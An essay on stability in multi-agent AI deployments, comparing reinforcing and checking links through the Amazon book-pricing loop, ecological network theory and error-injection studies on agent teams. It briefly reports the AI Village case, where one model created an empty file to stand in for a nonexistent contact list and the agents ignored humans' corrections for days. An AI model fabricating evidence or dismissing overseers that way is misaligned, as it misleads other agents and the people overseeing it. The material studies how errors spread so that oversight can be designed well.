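# Reinforcing and checking between AI systems: which makes multi-model deployments less stable

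## What reinforcing, checking and stability mean

A multi-model deployment is a set of AI systems that people put to real use together, along with the channels that connect them. One system might search for information, another write it up and another review the result, each reading what the others produce. A system that receives a wrong figure may build on it and make the mistake worse, which is reinforcing, or test the figure and send it back, which is checking. Anyone who designs or approves such a deployment needs to know whether relying heavily on reinforcing makes it less stable than relying heavily on checking. Here, a deployment is "stable" if it tends to return to its normal behaviour after a small disturbance.

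### Two booksellers and one loop

A clear small example, without AI, comes from Amazon in spring 2011, when two sellers each offered a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print classic of developmental biology. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper new one was listed at $1,730,045.91. In *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, the biologist Michael Eisen describes checking the page every day until he worked out the pricing rules. Once a day the seller "profnath" set its price at 0.9983 times the price of its rival, "bordeebook". Some hours later bordeebook reset its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Profnath presumably wanted to be slightly cheaper. Eisen guesses that bordeebook did not own the book and set its price high enough to cover buying a copy elsewhere if an order came in.

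Each rule is defensible on its own, but together they multiply the price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, every day. At that rate the price doubles roughly every three days, and a $135 book passes $23 million in about 51 days. The price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because a human had looked at it, and bordeebook's dropped to $134.97. That is again 1.27059 times profnath's price, so bordeebook was still using the same rule after the reset.

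The factor of 1.268 is the loop's gain. Gain is the factor by which a link, or one full trip round a loop, multiplies a disturbance. Disturbances grow when the gain is above 1 and fade when it is between 0 and 1.

Eisen points out that neither program had a sanity check on its prices. If bordeebook's program had contained a maximum of $200, the two prices would have climbed to $200 and $199.66 and stayed there. If bordeebook had instead marked up by 0.1 per cent rather than 27, the product of the two factors would have been about 0.9993, and the prices would have fallen slowly. Either change stops the runaway, but the cap limits the price without reducing the gain, so the book stays at an unreasonably high price.

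The smaller markup also has a flaw, because a rule that only multiplies the rival's price can settle only at zero. To settle at any other price, the rule must also include a fixed amount. If one seller copied the other's price, and the other charged $25 plus half of its rival's, both prices would settle at $50. If something then pushed the price $8 away from $50, the gap would shrink to $4, then $2, then $1 over successive rounds.

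### Agents and links in a report-writing team

An agent is an AI model set up to take steps towards a task, often with tools and memory. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, describe its working cycle as planning, acting, observing the outcome and repeating. A link is a channel by which one system's output affects what another does. It may be a message, a call from one program to another or, as people tend to forget, a file that two agents both read and write. The companies that Reid and colleagues consulted in mid-2026 rarely connected agents on purpose, apart from coding tools that hand subtasks to worker agents, but agents working for different employees could still interact through shared documents, calendars and codebases.

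Take a team of three agents that produces market reports. A searcher collects sources and figures, a writer turns them into a draft, and a reviewer compares the draft with the sources before anyone receives it. Now let the searcher misread a chart and report sales of 105,000 units where the chart shows 10,500. (The slip comes from an invented supply-chain case in Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*. There, one agent orders materials for the inflated figure, the next reorganises the factory and the last books a fleet of trucks. None of them makes the number any worse. They just act on it.)

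The searcher's link to the writer is a reinforcing link, meaning that it makes the receiver more likely to repeat or build on the sender's output, whether that output is right or wrong. The reviewer provides a checking link, in which one system, the checker, tests another's output and can reject or correct it. The checker can be an AI model or an ordinary program.

A checking link must meet both halves of that definition. If the reviewer's objections go into a log that nobody reads, there is no checking link. A reviewer that never opens the sources and approves whatever sounds fluent also provides little checking. Its approval makes the 105,000 look better supported than before, so the link is reinforcing even though the system is called a reviewer.

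A feedback loop is a chain of links that leads back to where it began. The writer and reviewer complete a loop each time the reviewer returns a draft. If finished reports go into an archive that the searcher consults next month, that creates a slower loop, because the wrong figure can come back as a source.

Microsoft's Researcher agent has an option called Critique, in which OpenAI's GPT generates a report and Anthropic's Claude reviews it before delivery. An alternative mode, Model Council, has GPT and Claude each write a full report on the same question, then adds a summary comparing them. Neither model works from the other's report, so they neither reinforce nor check each other while writing.

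### How the worry reached AI safety

AI safety research has mostly studied one system at a time. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) describe the risks this approach misses, and list "destabilising dynamics" among seven factors that can make groups of AI agents fail. Game theorists usually ask which equilibria a group of agents can reach and whether those are good ones. Hammond and colleagues think this is too static for agents that keep adapting to each other. They prefer to treat the group as a dynamical system, meaning a set of quantities that change over time according to rules, and to ask whether the system settles, cycles, runs away or jumps.

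Their main historical case is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes amid a surge of automated trading. Later studies concluded that high-frequency trading programs contributed to the crash but did not cause it. Hammond and colleagues worry about the speed of such cases, since a loop between machines can complete many rounds before a person reacts. They mention the two booksellers in a footnote, as an amusing and harmless example.

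They acknowledged that this part of their report had little evidence about modern AI. Most of the evidence came from small abstract games with simple learning algorithms. One exception was a 2023 demonstration by Fort, who connected OpenAI's GPT-4 with vision to the image generator DALL-E 3 so that each worked on the other's output. The loop's stability depended on its initial input. Experiments with groups of language models have since added much more evidence.

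### The forms instability takes

Runaway growth is the booksellers' case: the gain is above 1, nothing caps it, and the disturbance grows until something outside the loop intervenes.

Lock-in occurs when a system settles into a state set by early accidents and does not return. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) traces the term to the economist Brian Arthur, who used it for technologies that win the market and then become very hard to displace. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) produced lock-in with 50 copies of one language model. They gave the agents two opposing opinions, then repeatedly picked an agent at random, showed it what all the others currently supported, and asked it to choose. On one question about gender, groups that started evenly split always drifted to the same side, but when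 45 of the 50 agents began on the other side, almost every run stayed there. The researchers could also move a group from one side to the other by adding 35 agents that never changed their answer, and the group did not move back after they removed those agents. On renewable energy against fossil fuels, however, groups of the same model ended up supporting renewables from every starting split the researchers tried.

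Oscillation, which means repeated swings without settling, is the form of instability that checking links are most likely to cause. For example, a reviewer finds a draft too long, the writer cuts too much, the reviewer asks for more detail, and the writer then adds too much. Delay makes this worse because the correction responds to a draft that has since changed. In the simple mathematical model that *Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief* (2026) analyses, a correction based on information five rounds old has to be about seven times weaker than an immediate one to stay stable. This result comes from equations, and the paper's runs with language models do not establish lasting oscillation.

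A deployment can also be unstable from one run to the next, so one good test run is weak evidence about how the next will go. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), Hashemi, Ji and colleagues had populations of agents recommend songs. Repeat runs gave nearly the same ranking when agents chose alone, but far more varied rankings when they could see earlier recommendations. Turning off random sampling in the models' outputs does not necessarily remove this variation. According to *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026), separate runs still begin from slightly different conditions, and repeated interaction can preserve or amplify the difference.

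Sudden joint failure doesn't quite fit with the rest, because it needs no link between the agents that fail. Reid and colleagues imagine a bank with five fraud-detection agents, all variants of one underlying model. Fraudsters find a phrasing that the model misreads, so all five agents miss the fraud together, and their agreement looks like high confidence. The deployment behaves normally until it receives that input. Removing reinforcing links would not help, since the agents shared the weakness before they exchanged any messages.

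### Stable and wrong

These forms are all different from inaccuracy. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event in the AI Village, a public experiment where models from several companies share a chat and a file system. One of them, OpenAI's o3, referred to a nonexistent list of 93 contacts. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look the list up, Sonnet created an empty file with a plausible name, and agents that later came across the file took it as proof that the list was real. According to Reid and colleagues, the four spent four days looking for the list, while humans repeatedly told them there was nothing to find. As a dynamical system, the group was very stable, because its belief kept returning after people disturbed it.

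False consensus, meaning lasting agreement among agents on a wrong claim, is therefore a kind of stability. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as "a stable failure state of error lock-in". Agents can also be unstable without ever being wrong, as when a writer and a reviewer endlessly swap two acceptable spellings of a company's name.

A loop can settle through mere repetition, which is another reason not to treat calm as a good sign. *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (2025) compares two loops built on the same model. In one, the model repeatedly paraphrased its own last output, and the text settled. In the other, it negated its last output each time, and nothing stable formed. Negating a text, unlike checking it, doesn't involve judging whether it is true, so the result isn't evidence against using reviewers. It does show that the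 kind of operation in a loop can determine whether the loop settles. Finding out whether a deployment is stable requires disturbing it and observing what happens, and its accuracy has to be tested separately against answers known to be right.

### Cooperation is a different matter

Whether AI systems reinforce or check each other is a separate question from whether they cooperate or compete. The booksellers were competitors, and their programs reinforced each other until the price reached $23 million. OpenAI and Anthropic are competitors too, but in Critique one company's model checks the other's as both work on the same report. The agents in the imagined supply chain all worked for one firm towards one plan, and still didn't stop the wrong number. Hammond and colleagues say more generally that their risk factors, including unstable dynamics, are largely independent of the agents' goals.

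Ecological results need the same care. In some models, communities are less stable when species benefit each other. Mutual benefit there refers to each species' effect on the other's numbers, not a shared goal, and two agents with a common goal can increase or reduce each other's errors.

Reinforcement also spreads correct answers. If the searcher reads the chart correctly, the link that would have passed on the 105,000 passes on the 10,500 instead, and the report could not be written without that link. In the opinion experiments of De Marzo and colleagues, the conformity that trapped some groups also brought evenly split groups to near-unanimity on the side the model already favoured. The questions were matters of opinion with no answer key, so the experiments cannot show how often the favoured side would be right.

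## What the theory of coupled systems predicts

Ecologists have argued for half a century over whether a small disturbance dies away or spreads when many species interact. Their mathematics describes coupled systems, in which the state of each part affects how fast the others change. It hardly depends on the parts being species, so researchers have also applied it to banks, nerve cells and gene networks.

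### Two species

Suppose two species live side by side in steady numbers, and a hard winter kills a few animals of one species. What happens next depends on self-damping, d, the rate at which each species would return to its normal number if left alone. It also depends on a, the effect of the second species on the first, and b, the effect of the first on the second. A positive effect means more of one species makes the other grow faster.

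These numbers form a two-by-two matrix, with −d on the diagonal and a and b in the other two corners. Any disturbance of the pair is a combination of patterns that grow or shrink at fixed rates, which are given by the matrix's eigenvalues. An eigenvalue can be a complex number. Its real part is the pattern's growth rate, so the pattern fades if the real part is negative, and its imaginary part determines how fast the pattern oscillates. The pair is stable if every eigenvalue has a negative real part.

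For two species the eigenvalues are −d ± √(ab), so for a given d, stability depends on the product ab. Let d be 1 and let both effects have size 2. If the species help each other or harm each other, ab is 4 and the eigenvalues are 1 and −3. The positive eigenvalue makes the system unstable. When the species help each other, both rise or fall together, ever faster. When they harm each other, one rises while the other falls. If one helps and the other harms, as with prey and predators, ab is −4 and the eigenvalues are −1 ± 2i, so the populations oscillate as they return to normal. Stronger effects would make the oscillations faster, but the real part would stay at −1.

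### May's circle

In 1972 the theoretical ecologist Robert May modeled a system of many species whose effects on one another follow no particular pattern. *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems* (Allesina and Tang, 2012) restates his model and then extends it. The model has S species, and each affects any other with probability C. The effects are random and as likely to help as to harm, and their standard deviation σ measures their typical size. Every species has the same self-damping d.

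When S is large, the eigenvalues fill a circle in the complex plane. Its centre lies at −d and its radius is σ√(SC). The system is stable if the whole circle lies to the left of zero, which gives May's condition:

σ√(SC) < d

The square root appears because helpful and harmful effects partly cancel. Each species is affected by about SC others, but the sum of that many random effects grows only as the square root of their number. With σ = 0.5, C = 0.1 and d = 1, a network of 10 species has a radius of 0.5 and is well within the stable range. At 40 species the radius is 1 and the circle touches zero. In large networks, a few more species or links can turn an almost certainly stable system into an almost certainly unstable one.

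Most ecologists had believed the opposite, that communities with many species and many links were more robust. Jacquet et al. (2016) describe two ways to restore stability in this picture. Stronger self-damping moves the circle to the left, and fewer species, fewer links or weaker effects shrink it.

### Squeezing the circle into an ellipse

The effects that two real species have on each other are usually related. Mutualists help each other (+,+), competitors harm each other (−,−), and predator and prey form a (+,−) pair. May left this out and chose the effects at random, so among his pairs that act in both directions, half are (+,−), a quarter are (+,+) and a quarter are (−,−). Allesina and Tang kept the number and typical size of the effects the same and changed only how the signs were paired.

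A preprint under the same title, Allesina and Tang (2011), has the easier derivation to follow. For every interacting pair, multiply the two effects together. Average those products over all the pairs and divide by σ², and call the result τ. The eigenvalues now fill an ellipse around −d, with these dimensions:

- half-width: σ√(SC) × (1 + τ)
- half-height: σ√(SC) × (1 − τ)

Only the width matters for stability, because it determines how far the real parts reach towards zero.

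For random pairs, positive and negative products cancel, so τ is 0 and the ellipse is May's circle. In a predator–prey network, every product is negative. If the effects follow a normal distribution, their average size is σ√(2/π), or about 0.8σ, so the average product is −(2/π)σ² and τ is about −0.64. The ellipse is then 0.36 times as wide as the circle and 1.64 times as tall. In a network where half the pairs are mutualists and half are competitors, every product is positive, so τ is about +0.64 and the ellipse is 1.64 times as wide as the circle.

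With σ = 0.5, C = 0.1 and d = 1 again, the random network reaches its stability limit at 40 species. The predator–prey network reaches its limit at about 303, about 7.6 times as many, because its ellipse is much narrower. The mixture of mutualism and competition reaches its limit at 15. All three networks contain effects of the same sizes, half of them positive and half negative.

This is the two-species calculation averaged over a whole network. The preprint shows that the variance of the eigenvalues is proportional to the average product. The variance can be negative because the eigenvalues are complex numbers, and a negative value means they are more spread out in the imaginary direction than in the real one. The predator–prey network therefore oscillates a lot but grows little.

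The preprint gives these thresholds as 40, 304 and 15 species, and the published paper, in *Nature*, gives them as 41, 303 and 15. The formula gives 302.9 for predator and prey, so 303 is right, and a random network of exactly 40 species is on the stability boundary. These differences don't affect the argument. A more important difference is that the preprint could state a condition for competition only when every species affects every other (C = 1), while the published paper covers any C.

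The *Nature* version also concludes, unlike the preprint, that a predator–prey network can be stable at any size if its pairs are tightly coupled. If σ stays fixed but the effects become more even in size, with fewer very weak ones, the limit on network size rises. With uniformly distributed sizes, τ falls to −0.75 and the limit in the example goes from about 303 species to 640. If all the effects were exactly the same size, τ would be −1 and the ellipse would collapse into a vertical line that never reaches zero. Weak interactions make these networks less stable, contrary to what many ecologists had thought, because a strong effect paired with a weak one gives a small product. A reviewer that detects every error but barely influences the writer forms a similarly uneven pair with it.

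### Mutual benefit, and why competition is no cure

Pure mutualism fails for a different reason. When every effect is positive, nothing cancels. If all the species rise together by one unit, each of them feels the sum of its whole row in the matrix, which on average is

(S − 1) × C × (average effect) − d

One eigenvalue lies apart from the rest, at this row sum. Once it passes zero, the species push one another's numbers up without limit. The positive part of the sum grows in proportion to the number of species, while the radius of May's circle grows only with the square root, so quadrupling the number of species roughly quadruples the positive part but only doubles the radius. Arranging the effects in pairs doesn't change this eigenvalue, because it depends on the total help each species receives.

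Allesina and Tang checked their formulas by generating 1,000 random matrices for each setting and finding the largest network that was stable at least half the time. The table gives their results for C = 0.1.

| Type of network | Signs | Largest stable size, d = 2σ | Largest stable size, d = 4σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested mutualism | (+,+) | 9 | 28 |
| Mutualism | (+,+) | 16 | 41 |
| Mutualism and competition mixed | (+,+) or (−,−) | 17 | 58 |
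| Competition | (−,−) | 17 | 62 |
| Random | any | 50 | 168 |
| Predator–prey, "niche" food web | (+,−) | 149 | 461 |
| Predator–prey, no further structure | (+,−) | 314 | 1,201 |

The worked example uses the column for d = 2σ. The formulas assume large networks, but these are small, and the resulting error is largest for mutualism. The row-sum formula predicts a limit of 26 species for mutualism, while the limit in the simulations is 16. With 16 species and C = 0.1, each species has only one or two partners, so the average row is a poor guide to any particular row. The published table also lists a predicted limit of 15, which doesn't follow from the formula beside it.

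Structure can make a network less stable. In a nested network, the specialists' partners are a subset of the generalists' partners, as when a rare bee visits only flowers that every other bee visits too. The generalists then have unusually large row sums, and the network becomes unstable sooner. In a deployment, an agent that exchanges drafts with every other agent would be the generalist. The stability limit for predator-prey networks also falls when they follow the niche model, which imitates the structure of real food webs, but it stays well above the limit for random networks.

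Competition is much less stable than random pairing. This may surprise anyone who hoped to stabilise a group of AI systems by setting them against each other. Its row sums are harmless, because competitors that all rise together push each other back down. But the two effects in each pair have a positive product, which spreads the other eigenvalues along the real axis towards zero.

Sontag (2018), *Monotone and near-monotone network structure (part I)*, classifies mutual inhibition as positive feedback, just like mutual activation. If A and B inhibit each other, a rise in A lowers B, which then holds A back less, so A rises further. Such a pair tends to end up in one of two states, with A high and B low or the reverse, and biologists regard it as a simple form of memory.

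Two agents can therefore oppose each other without either one checking the other. Two agents that keep overwriting each other's edits form a (−,−) pair, as do two reviewers that can each dismiss the other's objections. Whichever reviewer objects first may silence the other permanently. A checker's objections, by contrast, grow when the error grows and stop when the error is gone.

### Different loops fail in different ways

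Calculating eigenvalues requires the strength of every effect, and biologists studying gene networks usually know only the signs. The biologist René Thomas proposed two rules for that situation. Multiply the signs of the links around a feedback loop. An even number of minus signs makes the loop positive, and an odd number makes it negative. Richard (2009), in *Negative circuits and sustained oscillations in asynchronous automata networks*, states the rules like this:

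1. A system can have several stable states only if it contains a positive loop.
2. A system can oscillate for ever only if it contains a negative loop.

The rule on stable states has the firmer proof. Soulé (2003) proved it for general systems of differential equations in *Graphic requirements for multistationarity*. Leaving aside certain degenerate cases, a system with at least two steady states must have a positive loop in its diagram of effects at some point in the space of possible states. The loop may not be positive at every point, because the sign of an effect may change with circumstances. For example, a loop through a reviewer may be negative for small errors but positive for a false claim that the reviewer accepts as true.

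Richard proved the rule for sustained oscillation in asynchronous automata, which are networks of units that take whole-number values and change one at a time. These networks are arguably closer to agents taking turns than differential equations are. In 2009 he knew of only partial results for continuous systems.

Both rules give conditions that are necessary but not sufficient. Soulé warns in *Mathematical approaches to differentiation and gene regulation* that a positive loop need not govern a network's behaviour, since that depends on how strong the interactions are. The positive-loop condition can also be too easy to meet. *Graphical Requirements for Multistationarity in Reaction Networks and their Verification in BioModels* (2018) reports that Thomas's original rule excludes almost nothing in chemistry, because a single reversible reaction creates a positive loop. The paper uses a stricter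 version that discounts such loops. The original rule probably has the same problem in most deployments, because any two agents that build on each other's drafts make a positive loop.

The rules are still useful because they connect each type of link to a type of failure. Reinforcing links make positive loops, which can lead to runaway growth, as with the two booksellers. They can also lead to lock-in, as when De Marzo and colleagues' conforming agents stayed on whichever side they had started on. A deployment in which every loop is negative cannot get locked into one of several stable states, but it can oscillate, and does so more easily when the correction is indirect.

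A simple calculation shows how much the route matters. Arrange some parts in a ring, give each one self-damping d, and let each affect the next with strength g. If the ring is positive, a disturbance grows as soon as g exceeds d, however many parts there are. If the ring is negative, the threshold depends on its length:

- With two parts, it never becomes unstable.
- With three parts, it becomes unstable when g exceeds 2d.
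- With four parts, the threshold is about 1.41d.
- With ten parts, it is about 1.05d.

In this model, a reviewer that deals directly with the writer is much safer than one whose objections pass through a planner, an editor and a summariser. With ten parts, the negative loop is barely more stable than the positive one, although it still fails differently, in widening swings.

### Microbes that help each other

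In *The ecology of the microbiome* (2015), Coyte, Schluter and Foster used ecological network theory to model the gut, which contains hundreds of microbial species. In their models, cooperating microbes can be efficient, but their networks are often unstable, and competition can help the host by damping cooperation. Limiting positive feedback and weakening the interactions both made communities more stable. They used these results to argue against the assumption, long held by many researchers, that cooperation keeps the gut community healthy and stable.

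According to Deines and Bosch (2016), in *Transitioning from Microbiome Composition to Microbial Community Interactions*, species that help each other become more and more abundant, drive competing populations to collapse and finally destabilise the whole community. The host has several ways to stop this. Its immune system can respond to a species according to its density. Keeping species apart reduces their contact, and feeding microbes directly from the gut wall makes them less dependent on each other's products. Each of these weakens a positive feedback loop without requiring any microbe to check another.

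Coyte and colleagues find competition stabilising and Allesina and Tang find it destabilising, but these findings are compatible because the two papers compare competition with different things. Replacing mutual help with competition lowers the large positive row sums that make mutualism so fragile, and Allesina and Tang also rank competition as slightly more stable than mutualism. They rank it as far less stable than predator-prey interactions, so competition can restrain runaway feedback but is still a poor way to build a stable network.

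Coyte and colleagues' argument rests mainly on models. Lopes, Amor and Gore (2024) later studied multiple stable states experimentally in *Cooperative growth in microbial communities is a driver of multistability*. They grew six species relevant to the human respiratory tract together, five bacteria and a yeast, and moved a hundredth of each culture into fresh medium every day for five days. Cultures that started with equal amounts of all six species ended up with very different compositions. When one species instead made up 95 per cent of the cells at the start, the outcome became predictable. Four of the species, when given this head start, each drove the other five extinct in all six repeats. The community thus had four stable states, and its starting composition determined which one it reached.

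The researchers expected mutual harm to be the cause, as in Sontag's pair of inhibitors. They tested this by growing each of the four dominant species in the liquid the others had left behind. One, *Moraxella catarrhalis*, strongly inhibited the rest, but the other three mostly helped their competitors grow. Three of the four also grew better when more of their own kind were present, and *Moraxella* died out below about 100,000 cells per millilitre when grown alone. Adding the nutrient glutamate weakened this dependence on numbers, and the community then had two stable states instead of four.

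That fits Thomas's rule well, since a species that grows better when more of its own kind are present is a positive loop with one member. But it isn't a direct test of Coyte and colleagues' claim, because the cooperation that mattered was within species, not between species. In some of the models, competition between species was also necessary to produce the two outcomes. The closest parallel in a deployment would be several copies of one model that grow more confident as more copies agree.

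### What ecologists object to

Many ecologists doubt that these results are very informative about real communities. As Dougoud et al. (2018) note, May's analysis assumes that the system is at equilibrium and is local, meaning that it describes what follows a small disturbance. A system that is stable in this sense can still move to another state after a large disturbance, as Lopes and colleagues' cultures would if someone replaced most of the cells. Allesina and Tang accept that natural systems probably operate far from a steady state, but defend the local method as the practical one for large networks whose details nobody can measure.

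A steady state must also be feasible, which in ecology means that every species has a positive population. The equations can have a stable equilibrium in which some populations are negative. Stone (2016), in *When Google Meets Lotka-Volterra*, examined 20 competing species and gradually increased the variation in their effects on each other. On a scale where May's limit is about 1, one species had already reached zero at 0.58, while the stability test did not fail until 1.04. A real community would therefore lose species long before it reached May's limit. Similarly, a reviewer's objections in a deployment might dwindle to nothing while the other agents carried on steadily.

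Stone also studied structural stability, which concerns changes to the effects themselves rather than to the populations. In his model of plants and pollinators, competition has to be strong enough to hold back runaway mutualism but not so strong that one competitor drives out another. The range between those limits narrows as mutualism gets stronger. It was also small when about 40 per cent of the possible mutualistic links were present, so modest changes in the effects could push the community out of it. Replacing one model in a deployment with a newer version changes the effects in this way, so a system that recovers from every wrong figure may still fail after an upgrade.

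May also assumed that all the parts respond at the same speed. Duthie (2018), in *Component response rate variation underlies the stability of highly complex finite systems*, generated a million random systems of each size from 2 to 50 parts, once with equal speeds and once with varied ones. Above 10 parts, more systems were stable with varied speeds than with equal ones. Varied speeds also made larger competitive and predator–prey networks more likely to be stable, but never mutualistic ones. Duthie cautions that varying the speeds does not necessarily stabilize a particular system and can destabilize a stable one. It also did not make steady states more likely to be feasible. In his random systems, the chance of a feasible steady state halves with each added species and is about one in a million for 20 species.

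The objection from explicit resources applies most directly to the microbial models, and Kevin Foster, who worked on the 2015 study, has since helped to make it. In *Metabolic ecology of microbiomes*, Bakkeren, Piskovsky and Foster (2025) point out that the usual equations link species directly and leave out the nutrients they compete for. One species' effect on another can change when a third arrives or disappears, so a table of pairwise effects may be out of date as soon as the membership changes. They still accept that cooperative communities tend to be less stable, and note that cooperation appears fairly rare in the human microbiome, but they doubt that the usual equations can forecast what a particular community will do. AI agents also share resources that a diagram of their messages leaves out, such as a common file or a limit on review rounds, and those can change one agent's effect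 on another.

### Treating a writer and a reviewer as predator and prey

Errors in a draft can be treated as prey and a reviewer's objections as predators. More errors produce more objections, and more objections leave fewer errors, so the two form a (+,−) pair, the most stable kind in the table. This mapping depends on several assumptions.

Review corrects errors only if both effects have the right sign. The reviewer must object more when the draft gets worse, and the writer must respond by removing more errors than it adds. If the reviewer never opens the sources, a misread sales figure produces no extra objections, so the first effect is zero and the error isn't corrected. The signs may also differ between kinds of error, since a reviewer that reliably catches arithmetic slips may be unable to catch an invented source.

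Self-damping is harder to justify. An animal population that grows too large runs short of food, but a false sentence in a draft does not fade by itself. If neither side had any damping, errors and objections would rise and fall in turn forever, in swings of constant size. Damping on one side is enough to make the swings die out. A reviewer that judges each draft afresh provides it, because its old objections disappear. A reviewer that remembers earlier complaints and repeats them after the writer has fixed the problem provides less damping.

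The system must also have a normal state to return to, though that state may be based on something false, as with the AI Village's nonexistent contact list.

The circle and the ellipse describe large random networks, so the limits of 15 and 303 do not apply to a team of three agents, which is neither large nor random. If someone can measure the agents' effects on one another, the designer can calculate the eigenvalues of the team's actual matrix.

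Timing may be the most serious problem. Allesina and Tang's conditions are all for differential equations, in which every part adjusts continuously, whereas agents usually work in rounds. In continuous time, a (+,−) pair with some self-damping stays stable however strong the correction is. In rounds, a correction more than twice the size of the error makes the error larger. Suppose a draft is 100 words too long and the writer cuts 250. It is now 150 words too short, so the writer adds 375, and it is 225 words too long.

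In a network, updating in rounds instead of continuously can remove the predator–prey advantage altogether. Suppose that all the agents update at once and that each new state depends only on what the others did in the round before. A disturbance then grows if the spectral radius, the largest distance of any eigenvalue from zero, is more than 1. An ellipse of eigenvalues stretched upwards is therefore as unstable as one stretched equally far sideways. With σ = 0.5 and C = 0.1, the predator–prey network fails at 15 members instead of 303, the same size at which the mixture of mutualism and competition fails. If each agent instead moves only a small part of the way to its new state in every round, the system behaves almost as it would in continuous time, and most of the advantage returns.

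## Mapping a deployment and estimating whether an error will spread

To work out whether a disturbance will grow in a real deployment, a designer needs to know which agents affect which others, and how strongly. Logs show which agents read which outputs. To measure how strongly agents affect each other, the designer can plant a harmless error, count the agents that adopt it, and put the counts into a simple epidemiological model.

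### Drawing the map

The logs are a better starting point than the design document because they record each agent's actual context, which is all the text a model reads before it produces an output. For the report-writing team, the design document might show a straight line from searcher to writer to reviewer and leave out the loops through returned drafts and archived reports. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes software that records messages, tool calls and calls to the underlying model as separate events. The software can also cause faults at those points, such as a dropped message or a delayed reply. It labels the faulty step in the log so that a tester can follow what happened afterwards.

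The next step is to draw an arrow from one agent to another whenever the first agent's output enters the second's context. A shared file produces an arrow from every agent that writes to it to every agent that reads it. The adjacency matrix, A, records these arrows as a table of zeros and ones, with a 1 in row i and column j if agent i reads agent j's output.

The next step is to mark each arrow as reinforcing or checking, based on what the receiver does with a wrong input rather than on its assigned role. Xie and colleagues planted an outdated notice about a data source in six teams, each built with a different popular software kit and each including a reviewer. In five teams, every agent repeated or relied on the notice. In the sixth, built with LangChain, 89 per cent did. The maps partly explain these results. LangChain's reviewer came last in a one-way chain, so no other agent read its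 objections. The CrewAI team's reviewer reported to a manager and did not read the other workers' messages directly.

A sensible rule is to mark an arrow as checking only if the logs contain a case where the receiver objected to an error and the output changed as a result. If the logs contain no such case, planting an error can produce one. Some reviewers will need a separate mark for each kind of error.

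### Planting an error and counting who adopts it

Testers plant errors because, as *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) points out, many communication faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for in a live deployment.

The simplest thing to plant is a meaningless codeword. Xie and colleagues generated a new random tag for every run and counted an agent as infected if its output contained the complete tag. A codeword is harmless and a program can count it reliably, but an agent can copy it without believing anything, so the count measures only copying.

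A plausible false claim is more like a real error, but its spread is harder to count. An agent may reword the claim or build on it without mentioning it. An agent may also mention the claim only to reject it, which isn't adoption. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) adds that an agent has not adopted a disputed value if it uses the value only to look up whether it is right. In a test copy of the report-writing team, the tester could add a nonexistent product with an invented sales figure to the searcher's notes, then search the drafts for that figure and for any total that includes it.

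In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran the same questions with and without a planted error, keeping everything else the same, to separate the error's effect from ordinary variation. They tested six team layouts on questions that require facts from several documents. Accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on the model, when the error was in an input that all the agents shared, and by about 2 to 4 points when only one agent received it.

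A single agent's position also affects how far an error spreads. Xie and colleagues tested two star-shaped teams, in which workers communicate only through a central agent. An error planted in the central agent reached everyone, but one planted in a worker produced infection rates of only 10 and 16 per cent. A tester who plants errors only in workers will therefore greatly overestimate such a team's safety.

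Estimates also vary less with more trials. Yu and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of different sizes and found that their estimates for each agent varied about a fifth as much with 100 measurements per agent as with five. Another 50 measurements reduced the variation only a little, so they chose 100.

### From counts to a growth rate

The model that Xie and colleagues use treats a false claim like an infection. Let sᵢ(t) be the probability that agent i holds the claim in round t. An agent that holds it drops it in the next round with probability δ, the recovery rate. An agent that does not hold it may adopt it from any agent it reads, with probability β for each one that holds it. If those attempts are independent, the chance that they all fail is the product of the separate chances of failure. The probability in the next round is therefore

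sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ) sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β sⱼ(t))]

where the product runs over the agents that agent i reads. The independence assumption is doubtful, since four agents repeating one claim may look like four confirmations of it.

While the claim is still rare, every s is small. The factor 1 − sᵢ(t) is then close to 1, and the square bracket is close to β times the sum of the sⱼ(t). Writing all the agents' probabilities as one list, s, gives

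s(t+1) ≈ [(1 − δ)I + βA] s(t)

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves the list unchanged. The largest growth factor per round is 1 − δ + βρ, where ρ is the spectral radius of A. The claim spreads at first if this exceeds 1, or equivalently if

βρ > δ

The recovery rate δ combines forgetting, self-correction and outside verification, so the model can represent a reviewer only as a higher δ or a lower β. Because it has no negative links, it cannot represent the predator–prey relationship between errors and objections, or a reviewer that overcorrects.

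To estimate β and δ, Xie and colleagues planted codewords in groups of five agents that exchanged messages for five rounds. They ran each layout 20 times and chose the β and δ that best reproduced the average spread. The table also lists each layout's spectral radius, which can be calculated from its links.

| Layout | ρ | β | δ | Agents with the codeword at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, each agent reads the one before | 0 | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
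| Chain with some random links back | 0 to 1.73 | 0.85 | 0.020 | 82% |
| Star, workers connected to a centre | 2 | 0.67 | 0 | 100% |
| Every agent reads every other | 4 | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

The growth condition concerns loops, so it fails for the chain, which has a spectral radius of 0 although the codeword reached nearly everyone.

β falls from 0.92 when an agent reads one other to 0.37 when it reads four. Perhaps an agent with four messages in front of it copies less from each. Whatever the reason, β is not a fixed property of a link, and a designer who removes links cannot assume that the old β still holds. Going from the fully connected layout to the star halves the spectral radius, but βρ falls only from 1.48 to 1.34.

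### Five agents who all read one another

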